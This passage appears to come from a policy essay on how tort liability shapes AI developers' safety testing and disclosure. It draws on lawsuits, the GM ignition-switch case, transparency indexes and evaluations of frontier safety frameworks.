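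There is also an opposite effect, because a testing record can win a negligence case. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI cites a public scorecard of GPT-4o's test results. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyer can tell executives that matching the industry's best testing practices offers some protection from bankruptcy.

Kierans and colleagues cite similar evidence from nuclear security, where researchers consulted judges, lawyers and insurers, who confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Their opinions carry some weight because they decide, argue and pay such claims, but a count of verdicts would be stronger evidence.

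The two effects probably apply to different kinds of testing. A developer that skips a test its competitors run looks careless, so liability should encourage standard tests. But no jury would expect open-ended research into dangers that nobody has yet described, so skipping it does not expose the developer to liability, while doing it and getting a bad result could lead to large damages. If this is right, liability discourages the research that matters most for new kinds of catastrophe. Nobody has yet tested this idea on AI developers.

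Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could change developers' incentives by allowing extra damages against one that injures someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired competent independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough without outside oversight before anyone is hurt.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that fault-based rules do this best. A claimant who has to prove carelessness will look for the emails, test reports and rejected proposals that show it, while a claimant under strict liability can win without them.

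Evidence from the car industry provides some support for this argument. Reynolds (2016), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, found that claimants' lawyers have directly helped start recalls. Reynolds partly credits the risk-benefit test for design defects, because a claimant usually has to hire an engineer to examine the design.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches are a well-known example. Brooke Melton died in 2010 in a Chevrolet Cobalt, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The federal regulator had earlier decided against a formal investigation. GM began recalling the cars in 2014. According to Galasso and Luo, it paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over switches linked to 124 deaths.

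Settlements can also keep information from the public. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons in 2013, months before the recall. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies and Google settled before a trial could make their internal records public.

Ramakrishnan accepts much of Jacob and Shapira's argument but doesn't think it defeats his malfunction rule, which would let some victims reach a jury without identifying the careless act. The prospect of punitive damages already gives the families suing OpenAI a strong reason to investigate. He also thinks it may be wrong to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else.

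Bad publicity may deter companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who says several studies have found this. But the effect seems to depend on who gets hurt. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no further loss attributable to reputation. Customers evidently didn't punish companies for harming other people. A chatbot company may therefore lose more business over the death of a user than over an AI agent that robs strangers.

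### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have recently become less open. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score them each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, based on whether they publish specific facts about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the drop comes from new questions and newly included companies, so it overstates how much individual developers changed.

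The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. Fear of lawsuits could explain the secrecy about data, especially after Anthropic's catalogues helped authors identify pirated books. It doesn't explain secrecy about computing power well, because that information is more useful to competitors than to claimants. IBM, xAI and Midjourney are American companies subject to much the same liability law, so the law can't explain most of the difference in how much they disclose.

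AI companies' published safety plans are weak too. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially by adopting one another's practices. The grades cover only the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

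Researchers will struggle to find out whether the new state laws help. Bennear compared thousands of factories in states with and without planning laws, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them operate in California, New York and Illinois, which leaves almost no unregulated group for comparison. Researchers could more easily study the many companies that build chatbots and agents on top of these models, because injuries there are common enough to count. But neither AI nor the older industries have had enough catastrophes to measure whether such laws prevent them.
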